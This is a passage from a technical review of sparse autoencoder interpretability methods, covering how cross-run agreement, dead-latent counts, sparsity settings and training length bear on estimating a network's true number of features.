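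When some features are more common than others, even dictionaries that are far too small can learn the common ones consistently across runs. Song and colleagues made some of 10 groups of features more common than others and found that the number of latents a group received grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.34. A group that was twice as common got about 2.5 times as many latents, and dictionaries recovered its features better. In a larger test with 400,000 features and 1,000 latents, the latents that were active more often also matched better between runs.

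### Other signals that change near the true width

In *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak varied dictionary width around a known feature count and tested whether latents combine in a simple way, rather than measuring agreement between dictionaries. They presented one feature alone, then another, then both together. If the first activates latent 3 and the second activates latents 8 and 11, the pair should activate exactly 3, 8 and 11. Their main score is the overlap between the expected and actual sets, from 0 to 1.

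With 500 or 1,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, very narrow dictionaries scored poorly. Scores rose sharply as the width approached the true count, then stayed high. But with 5,000 features, some dictionaries with fewer than 5,000 latents scored well, so using this rise to estimate G would give too low a number.

A dictionary can score high on this test without having the correct directions. If every latent were always active, it would score a perfect 1. Bolik and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they took their true directions from a dictionary for Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google. Scores could be high for very narrow dictionaries, were worst at a width of around 200, and improved again at larger widths. Bolik and colleagues suggest that the narrowest dictionaries used the same few latents to represent many different inputs.

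Bolik and colleagues' data were also much denser than Conjecture's. Each feature was active on a fifth of inputs, so about 1,000 of the 5,000 features were active at once, as many as there were dimensions. They report similar results at other densities in smaller tests. Still, the study supports only the idea that something changes near the true width. It doesn't show that the directions in different dictionaries agree there.

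*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used activations from a trained network instead of artificial ones. The network had 64 hidden neurons and learned three tasks, each of which was to tell whether a group of 4 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The exact number of features is unknown, but such simple tasks limit it. The study trained dictionaries with 32 to 1,024 latents and counted the features in use, but did not compare the dictionaries with each other. With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off as the dictionaries grew, although a penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely. With a penalty of 0.01, the count was still rising at the largest width. A count that keeps rising may therefore mean that the penalty is too weak, even when the number of features is small.

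### Tests in which training misses the features

The comparison assumes that a dictionary of the right width will usually learn the right features, but in two studies from 2026, most dictionaries did not.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) used 256 random features in 64 dimensions. In some versions of the data, certain features appeared only together with a "parent" feature, as "dog" would appear only with "animal". Between 4 and 8 features were active at a time, depending on how many were nested this way. Plascencia trained standard autoencoders with an L1 penalty at ten combinations of nesting, penalty and width, with 20 seeds each. Of these 200 runs, 180 had the correct width of 256 and 20 had a width of 512.

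A run counted as a full recovery if every true feature had its own latent at a cosine of at least 0.95. No run achieved this. At the correct width, at most 0.5% of features met the threshold on average, and at width 512 the share was 3.6%. The median feature's best match had a cosine between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings, compared with about 0.34 for random directions.

The reconstructions, meanwhile, were almost perfect, with an error of at most about 0.1% of the signal. The dictionaries achieved this by using far too many latents at once. In the version without nesting, about 123 of the 256 latents were active on a typical input, compared with 8 true features.

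Plascencia doubled the number of updates for the best setting at the correct width, but the median cosine rose only from 0.727 to 0.729. Switching to the small random batches that researchers normally use gave 0.739. Plascencia then used this faster method to train 3,300 more dictionaries across the whole range of settings. None recovered all the features, although a third of them had only 128 latents, too few to do so. The highest share of features recovered at any setting was 4.6%, again at width 512.

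The penalties may be part of the explanation. Conjecture and Plascencia scale their losses differently, and Plascencia's features are about three times as strong. Adjusted for both differences, Conjecture's good range of 0.03 to 0.3 corresponds to roughly 0.02 to 0.2 in Plascencia's loss, but Plascencia tried penalties only up to 0.01. However, the match with the true features was already getting worse as the penalty rose from 0.003 to 0.01, so it isn't clear that a stronger penalty would have helped.

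The other study, the test by Korznikov and colleagues described earlier, had 32 features per dimension. They point out that earlier synthetic tests typically had only about two, while researchers often train dictionaries with 32 or more latents per dimension. Besides TopK, they tried three designs that control sparsity less rigidly. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains a series of nested dictionaries together. In the version with unequal frequencies, the most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. Almost all the directions that the dictionaries recovered belonged to the most common features.

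The table compares the conditions of the tests at the correct width.

| Test | Features | Dimensions | Active at once | Design | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 512 | 256 | 5 | L1 | Nearly complete |
| Song and colleagues | 16 | 8 | 3 | TopK | Average cosine 0.97 |
| Song and colleagues | 16 | 8 | 3 | L1 | Average cosine 0.63 |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 4–8 | L1 | 0–0.5% of features |
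| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | TopK | 99.9% of features |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | Three others | Almost none |
| Korznikov and colleagues, unequal frequencies | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | TopK | 43% of features |
| Korznikov and colleagues, unequal frequencies | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | Three others | 7–9% of features |

Crowding alone doesn't explain the failures, because TopK succeeded with 32 features per dimension while L1 dictionaries failed with 2 and 4. The L1 dictionaries did well only in Conjecture's data, which had about one active feature for every 50 dimensions, compared with one for every 3 to 16 in the other tests. The tests differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but Conjecture's result comes from the easiest conditions in the table.

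TopK's success may not carry over to real networks, because in all these tests the researchers set k to the true number of active features, which nobody knows for a real network. Korznikov and colleagues also suspect that TopK's advantage is particular to their synthetic data, because trained TopK dictionaries did only slightly better on a language model than versions with some parts frozen at random values.

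Since the outcome depends heavily on the conditions, a researcher should first test the procedure on synthetic data that resemble the real data in dimension, L0 and spread of frequencies. This takes little compute at small sizes. Plascencia's 3,300 extra runs took 29.5 hours on graphics processors. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides synthetic data with known features for diagnosing such failures.

### What the comparison would show when training fails

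Neither Plascencia nor Korznikov and colleagues measured agreement between dictionaries, so what follows is inference.

In Plascencia's data, a researcher could probably tell from the comparison that the dictionaries were unreliable, rather than being misled by a false count. If the errors in different runs are unrelated, two latents that each have a cosine of 0.57 with a feature will have a cosine of about 0.33 with each other, which is no better than chance. Even at the best setting for the correct width, agreement would be only about 0.53. The matched count would then be close to zero at every width.

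A researcher who looked only for a bend could still go wrong. At one setting, the average number of recovered features rose from about 0.3 at width 256 to 9 at width 512. If the matched count rose too, the researcher might conclude that there are more than 512 features when there are 256. The comparison would be even more misleading if all runs made the same errors, because wrong dictionaries would then agree closely. Plascencia's runs ended with nearly identical losses at each setting, but that doesn't show whether they learned the same directions.

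Unequal frequencies are more dangerous because the comparison could then give a convincing wrong answer. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, TopK recovered about 1,380 of the 3,200 features, and the other designs recovered between about 220 and 290. If every run finds the same common features, those features will match well across runs. If wider dictionaries also miss the rarer ones, the matched count will level off at about 1,400 for TopK or 250 for the other designs, instead of 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues trained only at the correct width, so we can't tell from their results whether the curve would level off or keep rising.

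The MMCS would not reveal this error. A dictionary with 1,380 good matches and 1,820 poor ones has the same average as one that is too wide because there are only 1,380 features. The two cases would differ in their unmatched latents. Conjecture expects most of these to be dead in a dictionary that is too wide, but latents that have not learned rare features may still be active.

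## Counting dead latents as a second signal

Conjecture also used the number of dead latents as evidence about G, separately from agreement. Counting them requires only one dictionary at each width, rather than a pair.

### Why a spare latent should fall silent

Suppose a dictionary already has one correct latent for every feature, and we add another. Under an L1 penalty, the extra latent lowers the loss only if its activation reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. A little error always remains, because the penalty makes the correct latents activate too weakly. If a feature has strength t and its latent has activation z, the loss is (t − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = t − λ/2.

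Suppose the extra latent, which has cosine c with that feature, activates by a small amount ε. The error falls by about λcε and the penalty rises by λε, so the loss rises by about λ(1 − c)ε. Only an exact copy, with c = 1, avoids this increase, so training should push the activation of any other spare latent towards zero. Once a latent no longer activates on any input, it gets no gradient and usually stays dead.

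The argument is weaker when features are active together. If two perpendicular features are both active at strength 1, representing them with separate latents takes a total activity of 2, but a single latent that points halfway between them takes only 1.41. A spare latent can therefore lower the total activity by representing a pair of features that often occur together.

If spare latents die, the number of living latents rises with dictionary width until it reaches G, then stays there. With 512 features, a dictionary of 1,024 latents should have 512 dead ones, and a dictionary of 4,096 should have 3,584. The living count is more useful to plot than the dead share, because the dead share keeps rising towards 100% after the living count levels off.

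In a TopK dictionary, a spare latent dies only if its activation never ranks among the k largest. If k exceeds the number of features active on an input, spare latents can fill the remaining places. So setting k a little high, as Song and colleagues suggest for recovering features, makes the number of dead latents less informative.

### The 2022 result

In Conjecture's synthetic data, latents almost never died in dictionaries up to the true width of 512. They began to die when the dictionary was wider or the penalty was too strong. The largest dictionary without dead latents had a width of 512, and the strongest penalty that left none at that width was 0.177, which is within the range that recovered the true features well. A researcher who only counted dead latents would have found the right width and a good penalty.

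As in the agreement test, the grid included the exact number of features. A single setting also doesn't show whether the width or the penalty caused the dead latents, so the method needs the whole grid.

Conjecture divided its penalty by the number of latents, so at the same setting, the penalty on each latent was an eighth as large in a dictionary of 4,096 as in a dictionary of 512. Lee Sharkey later regretted this choice because the number of features stays fixed as the dictionary grows. The weaker penalty should have helped spare latents stay active, and it may be one reason Conjecture found no dead latents in a language model.

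### How long a latent must stay silent

Conjecture's window for counting dead latents was 128,000 inputs for the synthetic data and 768,000 for the language model. A latent for a rare feature can stay inactive that long by chance. If the feature occurs independently in each input with probability p, its latent stays inactive for N inputs with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−pN). The table gives this probability for three windows.

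| Feature occurs once in | 128,000 inputs | 768,000 inputs | 10 million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 inputs | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 100,000 inputs | 28% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 million inputs | 88% | 46% | under 0.1% |
| 10 million inputs | 99% | 93% | 37% |

Features in text also come in bursts. For example, a document that mentions a person once often mentions them again. This makes long stretches without a given feature more likely than the table indicates. If the window is too short, the count of live latents leaves out rare features and may level off near the number of common ones.

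Later studies have used different rules. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, call a latent dead if it is active on fewer than one input in a million, which is fewer than 20 of their 20 million test tokens (words or pieces of words). Counting dead latents with several windows would show how much an estimate depends on the rule.

### Latents that die for other reasons

A penalty can kill latents that the dictionary needs. Anthropic researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread in February 2024 that the L1 penalty was killing latents before they learned a useful direction. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes a dictionary for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 that started with no dead latents, but at the strongest penalty about 80% died during training.

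The optimiser can have the same effect. If the learning rate is too high, latents can overshoot early in training and collapse to zero. Adam, the usual optimiser, also keeps a running average of each latent's past gradients. When a latent has been inactive for a long time, this average is out of date, so if the latent briefly activates, it can receive an oversized update that makes it inactive again.

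Uneven feature frequencies also cause dead latents. Choi and colleagues generated data with 3,072 features in 768 dimensions and trained dictionaries with the same number of latents, so none were spare. When all features were equally common, iSAE, a variant of TopK meant to give consistent results across seeds, had 440 dead latents, and the other five existing designs they tried had none. When each feature's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, TopK dictionaries had 22 dead latents, standard L1 dictionaries had 275 and iSAE had 1,035.

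That left iSAE with 2,037 living latents. Doubling the number of features to 6,144, with as many latents, raised this only to 2,150. The number of living latents can therefore level off at a limit set by the training method rather than by the data.

#### Constant offsets

Simon and colleagues studied a cause of dead latents that acts before training starts. Suppose that one neuron's value is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent whose encoder weight on that neuron is +0.01 starts with a contribution of +10 on every input, so it is always active, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 starts with a contribution of −10 and never activates.

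They measure the problem by γ, the length of the mean activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For a randomly initialised encoder, the share of latents that are negative on every input is about

Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs. At γ = 1 almost no latents start dead. At γ = 5 about 20% do, and the share approaches 50% as γ grows. TopK dictionaries lose more, because a latent must also rank among the k largest. For 100 latents with k = 5, Simon and colleagues' formula gives about 79% dead at γ = 5 and a limit of 95%.

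The synthetic data had 100 features in 50 dimensions, with 5 active at a time. The dictionaries had 100 latents by default, one for each feature, so none should have died. But when γ was 30 or more, 75–90% of the latents were still dead after 2 million training steps. Counting the live latents would have given an estimate of 10 to 25 features instead of 100.

Recovery is slow because a latent that is negative on every input can revive only when the autoencoder's learned offset absorbs the mean. At these values of γ, the offset had absorbed only 50–70% of the mean by the end of training. Starting the offset at the mean left almost no dead latents at γ = 40 and raised the MMCS against the true features from 0.38, about what random directions would score, to 0.97.

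The same happens in real networks. With identical settings, almost none of the dictionary latents were dead on the language model GPT-2, while 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. In the protein model ESM3, the dead share ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the layer. A researcher comparing counts of living latents across those layers could easily mistake a difference in offsets for a difference in the number of features.

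Results from ESM3 are also evidence that the dead latents were not surplus capacity. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a latent that detected them well. An uncentred dictionary of 8,192 latents captured 73, while a centred one of 2,048 captured 100.

Latents can still start dead after centring. In the genome model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 directions carry 99% of the variance, and latents not aligned with them rarely reach the top k. After centring, 73% of latents still started dead. Rescaling the data so that every direction had equal variance prevented these deaths.

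Offsets are a smaller concern for language models, since Simon and colleagues could train dictionaries without dead latents on every one they tried. Counting dead latents before the first training step is still worthwhile, because latents already dead then are not evidence about G.

### Spare latents that stay alive

Researchers often raise the living count by reviving dead latents, because unused latents waste compute. Resampling gives a dead latent new weights that point towards inputs the dictionary reconstructs badly. An auxiliary loss called AuxK trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. Both methods make the dead count a weaker signal, but switching them off also removes their protection against spurious deaths. Centring avoids this conflict, because it removes a cause of spurious deaths without pushing spare latents to stay active.

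A sparsity setting that lets many latents be active at once can keep nearly every spare latent alive. In one test, Simon and colleagues trained centred TopK dictionaries of 8,192 latents with k = 64. Fewer than 6% of the latents died, and the MMCS against the true features was at least 0.98. Counting live latents would therefore have given an estimate of over 7,700 features. The true number was 100 if the test used their default data, in which 5 features are active at a time.

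Noise can also keep spare latents alive. Under an L1 penalty, a spare latent lowers the loss by activating whenever the noise along its direction exceeds λ/2. Even if λ/2 is four standard deviations of the noise, this happens on about one input in 30,000, or four times in a window of 128,000. The latent then counts as alive without representing anything. Conjecture listed noise as one possible reason for the lack of dead latents in its language model. Feature splitting also keeps latents alive, since each of the narrower latents activates on its own inputs.

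Spare latents can also survive as duplicates. Choi and colleagues counted these by grouping live latents whose directions were all close to each other and averaging the results over cosine thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9. They did this while developing a method that replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best activations on each input. Two additions improve the search by correcting the activations for the shrinkage that the sparsity penalty causes and by penalising similar latents that are active together. The table shows dictionaries of 12,288 latents on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with 108 to 133 latents active at a time.

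| Version | Dead | Living | Duplicates among the living |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 9,767 | 2,521 | 2,144 |
| With shrinkage correction | 0 | 12,288 | 3,191 |
| With similarity penalty | 8,652 | 3,636 | 239 |
| With both | 0 | 12,288 | 0 |

The number of living latents ranges from about 2,500 to the full width, even though the model, layer and width are the same. The shrinkage correction made the largest difference, partly because it allowed a weaker sparsity penalty.

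On the vision model CLIP, the search alone left no dead latents, but 9,270 of the 12,288 latents were duplicates. Subtracting the duplicates would leave 3,018, which is too low because Choi and colleagues count every member of a group as a duplicate, and each group still represents at least one direction. If all the groups were pairs, there would be 4,635 groups and about 7,650 distinct directions. The count should therefore include one latent from each group.

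Removing duplicates doesn't guarantee that the count levels off. Choi and colleagues trained dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents on another vision model, DINOv2. With BatchTopK, nearly all the latents were alive and distinct at every width, so the count of living latents grew in proportion to the width. A dictionary can also be wrong even if all its latents are alive. In their synthetic test with 6,144 equally common features, no iSAE latents died, but the average cosine with the true features was only 0.19, barely above chance.

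### The living count in Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports the share of latents that were silent over 10 million tokens in three of Anthropic's large dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, each of a different width. Multiplying each width by the share of latents that were not silent gives the living count.

| Width | Dead share | Living latents |
|---|---|---|
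| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The living count kept rising by about 63% for each doubling of the width, both from 1 to 4 million and from 4 to 34 million. The jump from 2% to 35% dead therefore isn't strong evidence that the width had passed G somewhere between 1 and 4 million. If the true count had been 2.7 million, 92% of the latents in the largest dictionary should have been dead.

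The number of living latents isn't a lower bound on G either, because some may be duplicates or pieces of split features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents, so they considered the deaths at least partly a training problem.

OpenAI's results from the same year support that view. Gao, la Tour and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. When they initialized each latent's encoder weights along its decoder direction and added the AuxK loss, only 7% of latents died in a dictionary of 16 million for GPT-4, which left about 15 million alive.

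Researchers now mostly treat dead latents as a defect to remove. By 2025, Anthropic was setting the encoder's starting offsets so that every latent initially activated at a chosen rate. *SynthSAEBench* describes dead latents as wasted capacity and a sign of training problems. In one of its results, Matryoshka dictionaries did worse at low L0, apparently because latents had died, even though 4,096 latents were already too few for the 16,384 features. As training improves, a low dead count becomes weaker evidence that a dictionary is too narrow.

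### Reading the two signals together

Including dead latents in the average lowers the MMCS, so the two signals are then not independent. To use them together, agreement should be measured as the share of living latents that have a one-to-one partner in a larger dictionary. Duplicates need merging first, since removing them from one CLIP dictionary lowered the average cosine similarity between seeds from 0.85 to 0.78.

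In the earlier example with 700 features, ideal dictionaries of 1,024 and 2,048 latents would have 324 and 1,348 dead latents. Each would have 700 living latents, all matched in the other dictionary. An estimate is most credible when the living count and the matched count level off at the same number. If reviving the dead latents then produces new matched directions, some of them had died for reasons other than spare width.

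| Agreement among living latents | Dead latents | Possible explanations | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Few | The dictionary is no wider than G, or its spare latents have split features in a consistent way | Train wider dictionaries |
| High | Many | The dictionary is wider than G, or training finds only the common features | Check that both counts level off at the same number, then revive the dead latents |
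| Low | Few | The dictionary is too narrow and mixes features, or spare latents are fitting noise, or training has not finished | Make no estimate yet; vary the sparsity setting and train for longer |
| Low | Many | The penalty or learning rate is too high, or the activations have a large offset | Make no estimate yet; centre the activations and lower the penalty or learning rate |

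## Setting sparsity and training length before reading a width

Low agreement can mean that a dictionary has the wrong width, the wrong sparsity setting, or too little training. The best sparsity setting and the necessary training time change with the width. If a researcher keeps them fixed while widening the dictionary, agreement can fall for reasons unrelated to G.

### A penalty that weakens with width

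In Conjecture's synthetic data, wider dictionaries needed larger L1 penalties, at least partly because Conjecture divided the penalty by the number of latents, J. A coefficient of α therefore penalized each unit of activation by only α/J.

Suppose that five features are active at a strength of 0.5 each, and that the penalty weight is 0.2 at width 512. Representing the features exactly takes a total activity of 2.5, so the penalty is 0.5. Doubling the width halves the weight but doesn't change the features, so the penalty on them falls to 0.25. Each activation falls short by half the weight, so the shortfall also halves, from 0.1 to 0.05.

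| Width | Weight per unit of activation | Penalty on the five features | Shortfall in each activation | Setting that restores the weight to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | α |
| 1,024 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 2α |
| 2,048 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 4α |
| 4,096 | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.013 | 8α |

If this were the only reason for the interaction, the best sparsity setting would grow in proportion to the width. Conjecture's good range at width 512, roughly 0.03 to 0.3, would become 0.12 to 1.2 at width 2,048. A researcher who kept the setting at 0.1 would be within the range at widths 512 and 1,024 but below it from 2,048 onwards. Agreement might then drop above the true count, as the method predicts, but partly because the penalty was too weak.

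Dividing the sparsity penalty by the dictionary width was meant to keep the penalty per latent roughly constant as dictionaries grew, but it made good settings harder to find, and Sharkey later regretted it. A latent that stays at zero adds nothing to the total activity, so dividing by the full width only weakens the penalty on the active latents. Summing the activations without dividing by width, as the standard loss does, avoids this problem.

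### Loss stickiness

Conjecture also used the two parts of the loss, the reconstruction error and the L1 term, to look for the right settings. It called the signal loss stickiness. At a fixed width, it raised the penalty setting and plotted both terms on a log scale. Each barely changed over a range of settings. Beyond these ranges, the reconstruction error jumped, and the L1 term eventually fell to zero because no latents were active. Recovery of the true features was high where the two flat ranges overlapped.

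To compare widths, Conjecture took the logarithm of each part, rescaled both to the same mean and spread, and added them. The combined score showed where the penalty was too strong, but it was harder to use for judging width. Conjecture reasoned that only a wide enough dictionary has a peak at its best penalty, because any amount of sparsity damages the reconstruction of one that is too narrow.

The researchers dropped this signal within months. They no longer liked how they had combined the two losses and thought it would probably be better to read them separately, though they had no theoretical objection to the signal. It also distinguished full from partial recovery less clearly than agreement or dead latents did.

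A plateau in L0 as the sparsity penalty varies may be more useful for setting sparsity. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU dictionaries on synthetic data with 11 features active on average. L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalties.

### Too few active latents

The main experiments used BatchTopK, which lets the researcher set L0 directly. The data had 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions. The most common feature occurred about seven times as often as the rarest, and some features tended to occur together while others tended not to. With 50 latents and the correct L0 of 11, the dictionary recovered the features exactly. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features.

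An example with two perpendicular features, A and B, shows why the mixing happens. Suppose A occurs alone on 40% of inputs, A and B occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. Both features have a strength of 1 when present, and only one latent can be active at a time. A dictionary with one latent for A and one for B reconstructs the first group exactly but misses a feature in the second, so its average squared error is 0.4. Tilting A's latent towards B, in a proportion of 0.6 to 0.4, increases the error on the first group but reduces it by more on the second, so the average falls to about 0.15. Keeping A's latent unchanged and turning B's into an equal mixture of A and B would reduce the error to zero.

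Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version for features at right angles and a simplified TopK dictionary. If some inputs have more than k active features, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. They saw this in a test with five features, of which two were active on average. They started a dictionary at the correct directions and set its L0 to 1.8. The latents for four of the features each gained some of the fifth feature's direction when those four tended to occur with the fifth, and a negative amount of it when they tended not to.

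Reconstruction error is therefore a bad way to choose the sparsity. At an L0 of 5 on the data with 50 features, the trained dictionary had an error of 2.73, while the true directions had an error of 4.88. Agreement between runs isn't a reliable test either, because which features mix depends on how they occur together in the data, so separate runs may well mix them in the same way.

### Measuring overlap within a dictionary

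Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's alternative is the overlap check mentioned earlier, which works because latents that have picked up some of the same feature point in more similar directions. The score is the average cosine over all pairs of latents, ignoring sign:

c = [ |cos(d₁, d₂)| + |cos(d₁, d₃)| + … + |cos(d_{J−1}, d_J)| ] / [ J(J − 1)/2 ]

If the latents for two perpendicular features each contain a component γ of a third feature, the cosine between the two latents is γ². In the data with 50 features, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

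In superposition, even correct directions overlap somewhat. Random directions in 512 dimensions have an average score of about 0.035. If every latent also contained a component of 0.1 along one shared direction, the score would rise only to 0.036, while a component of 0.3 would raise it to about 0.09. The score therefore detects heavy mixing better than light mixing, and a single value is hard to interpret without others from the same width.

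To use it before a width comparison, a researcher would train dictionaries of one width at several values of L0 and choose the value with the lowest score. They would need to repeat the search at other widths, because a narrower dictionary represents fewer features. In the same synthetic data, the 25 most common features have a combined L0 of 7.6. Dictionaries with only 25 latents had the least overlap near that value, although they still mixed in some of the features they had too few latents to represent separately.

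The best L0 should stop rising once the dictionary's width exceeds the true count, but this would be only weak evidence about G. In this data, the ten rarest features together add less than 1 to L0, so the curve would look nearly flat by 40 latents.

Using the same k for every width gives the narrow dictionaries too many active latents. If a researcher can run only one value of k, the best value for the widest dictionary is the safer choice, though it may keep more spare latents alive.

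Lowering L0 to the right value during training is also safer than raising it. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to 11, the dictionary still learned the correct features, but many latents stayed wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11.

### The check on Gemma-2-2b

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared their score with a separate test. They trained classifiers on over 100 tasks to detect known concepts from a few latents. The classifiers did best at an L0 of around 200 in dictionaries of 32,768 latents for layer 5 of Google's open model Gemma-2-2b.

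The overlap score had no clear minimum there. It rose steeply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range of higher values, and its lowest point was somewhere in that flat range. They had to read the answer from the bend just before the steep rise. At layer 12, the minimum was at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. They recommend using the score to rule out L0 values that are clearly wrong, especially those that are too low, rather than to find an exact optimum.

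A good classifier score also shows only that latents correspond to concepts that people chose to test. A single L0 may not suit the whole dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that at an L0 of 750, some latents were active too often and others too rarely. They tested how the best L0 changes with width only on synthetic data, so a researcher comparing widths on a language model would first have to find out how it changes there.

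Their results are still a reason for caution with published dictionaries. Most of the dictionaries they found on Neuronpedia, a public collection, had an L0 below 100. If that is too low, two published dictionaries of different widths may agree partly because both mix the same features together.

### Wider dictionaries need more training

In a TopK dictionary, a latent learns mainly from the inputs on which it is active. With k = 64 and a billion training tokens, each latent is active on average on 7.8 million tokens in a dictionary of 8,192 latents, but on only about 490,000 in a dictionary of 131,072.

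*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that the number of tokens needed for the loss to converge grew roughly as the width to the power 0.6 for GPT-2 small and 0.65 for GPT-4. A dictionary twice as wide therefore needs about 1.5 to 1.6 times as many tokens, and one 64 times as wide needs about 12 to 15 times as many. Training until the loss converges may still not be enough for a width comparison, because the dictionary's directions can keep changing afterward.

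Undertraining can produce a false plateau. Suppose the share of latents with a match falls from 60% at width 8,192 to 35% at 16,384 and 18% at 32,768, only because the wider dictionaries are less well trained. The matched counts would be about 4,900, 5,700 and 5,900. The curve would seem to level off near 6,000 even if the network had a million features.

### How width, sparsity and training time affect agreement

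Paulo and Belrose started with Pythia-160M dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on 8 billion tokens, then varied one setting at a time. Agreement between seeds fell as they increased width or k, and rose as they trained for longer. They concluded that dictionaries seem to diverge as they grow, but they trained the wider ones on the same 8 billion tokens, so undertraining may explain some of the fall. They also compared seeds at the same width, not dictionaries of different widths.

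A larger study found no consistent effect of width. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained TopK dictionaries from many seeds and called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a match for it at a cosine of 0.7 or more. The table gives the share of stable latents in some of their settings.

| Model and layer | Width 16,384 | Width 32,768 | Width 65,536 |
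|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% | 47% | 43% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42% | 56% | 63% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% | 57% | 32% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 68% | 63% | 51% |

Multiplying the share of stable latents by the dictionary's width gives their number. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, this number rises with width from about 8,400 to 18,600 to 20,700, which looks like levelling off. At layer 4, it rises from 6,900 to 18,300 to 41,500. In the widest layer 7 dictionary, 47% of latents were unstable, meaning they had a match in at most 5% of other runs, compared with 10% at half the width. A training problem is therefore at least as plausible an explanation for the levelling off as a true feature count near 20,000.

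Longer training reduces the disagreement between runs but doesn't remove it. For GPT-2 dictionaries of 16,384 latents, the share of unstable latents fell as Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million tokens, but it levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion. They attribute much of the remaining instability to groups of features that share a low-dimensional region of activation space, which different runs represent with different directions.

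The number of active latents, k, can matter more than the width. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, with three seeds for each k. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both other runs.

| k | Stable after 1 billion tokens | Dead |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64% | 0.2% |
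| 128 | 56% | 1.4% |
| 256 | 3% | 69% |

Dead latents don't fully explain the collapse at k = 256, since only about 16% of the living latents were stable. Longer training also made more latents stable. At k = 64, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion, excluding latents with a match in only one of the other runs.

Choosing k to maximise agreement would therefore favour low values. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that raising k from 32 to 80 on GPT-2 lowered the stable share from 62% to 50%. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest that many dictionaries already have too few active latents. These findings are compatible if a low k makes every run mix the same features. A k of 256 may also be too high for Pythia-70M, whose activations have only 512 dimensions. The researcher should choose k by some other test before comparing agreement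 across widths.

### When training has gone on long enough

Reconstruction is a poor guide to training length as well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with one trained on 500 million. The BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B were scored on how well their reconstructions preserved the model's predictions, where 1 is perfect. Those trained on 5 million activations scored on average only 0.007 below those trained on 500 million.

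The directions had converged much less. The table shows the share of latents with a counterpart in the dictionary trained on 500 million activations, using Paulo and Belrose's strict test with a cosine threshold of 0.7.

| Model | Design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU with L1 | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU with L1 | 19% | 25% | 30% |
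| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU with L1 | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |

Many latents had an identifiable partner long before their directions were closely aligned. In the Gemma BatchTopK dictionary trained on 5 million activations, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of latents, but the average cosine between matched decoder directions was only 0.45.

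A researcher can look for this pattern in the best-match cosines, which otherwise tend to be either low or high. In the Qwen BatchTopK dictionary trained on 50 million activations, 49% of latents had a counterpart at a threshold of 0.5 but only 18% at 0.7, so almost a third had best matches between those thresholds. Many matches in this middle range may mean that training should continue.

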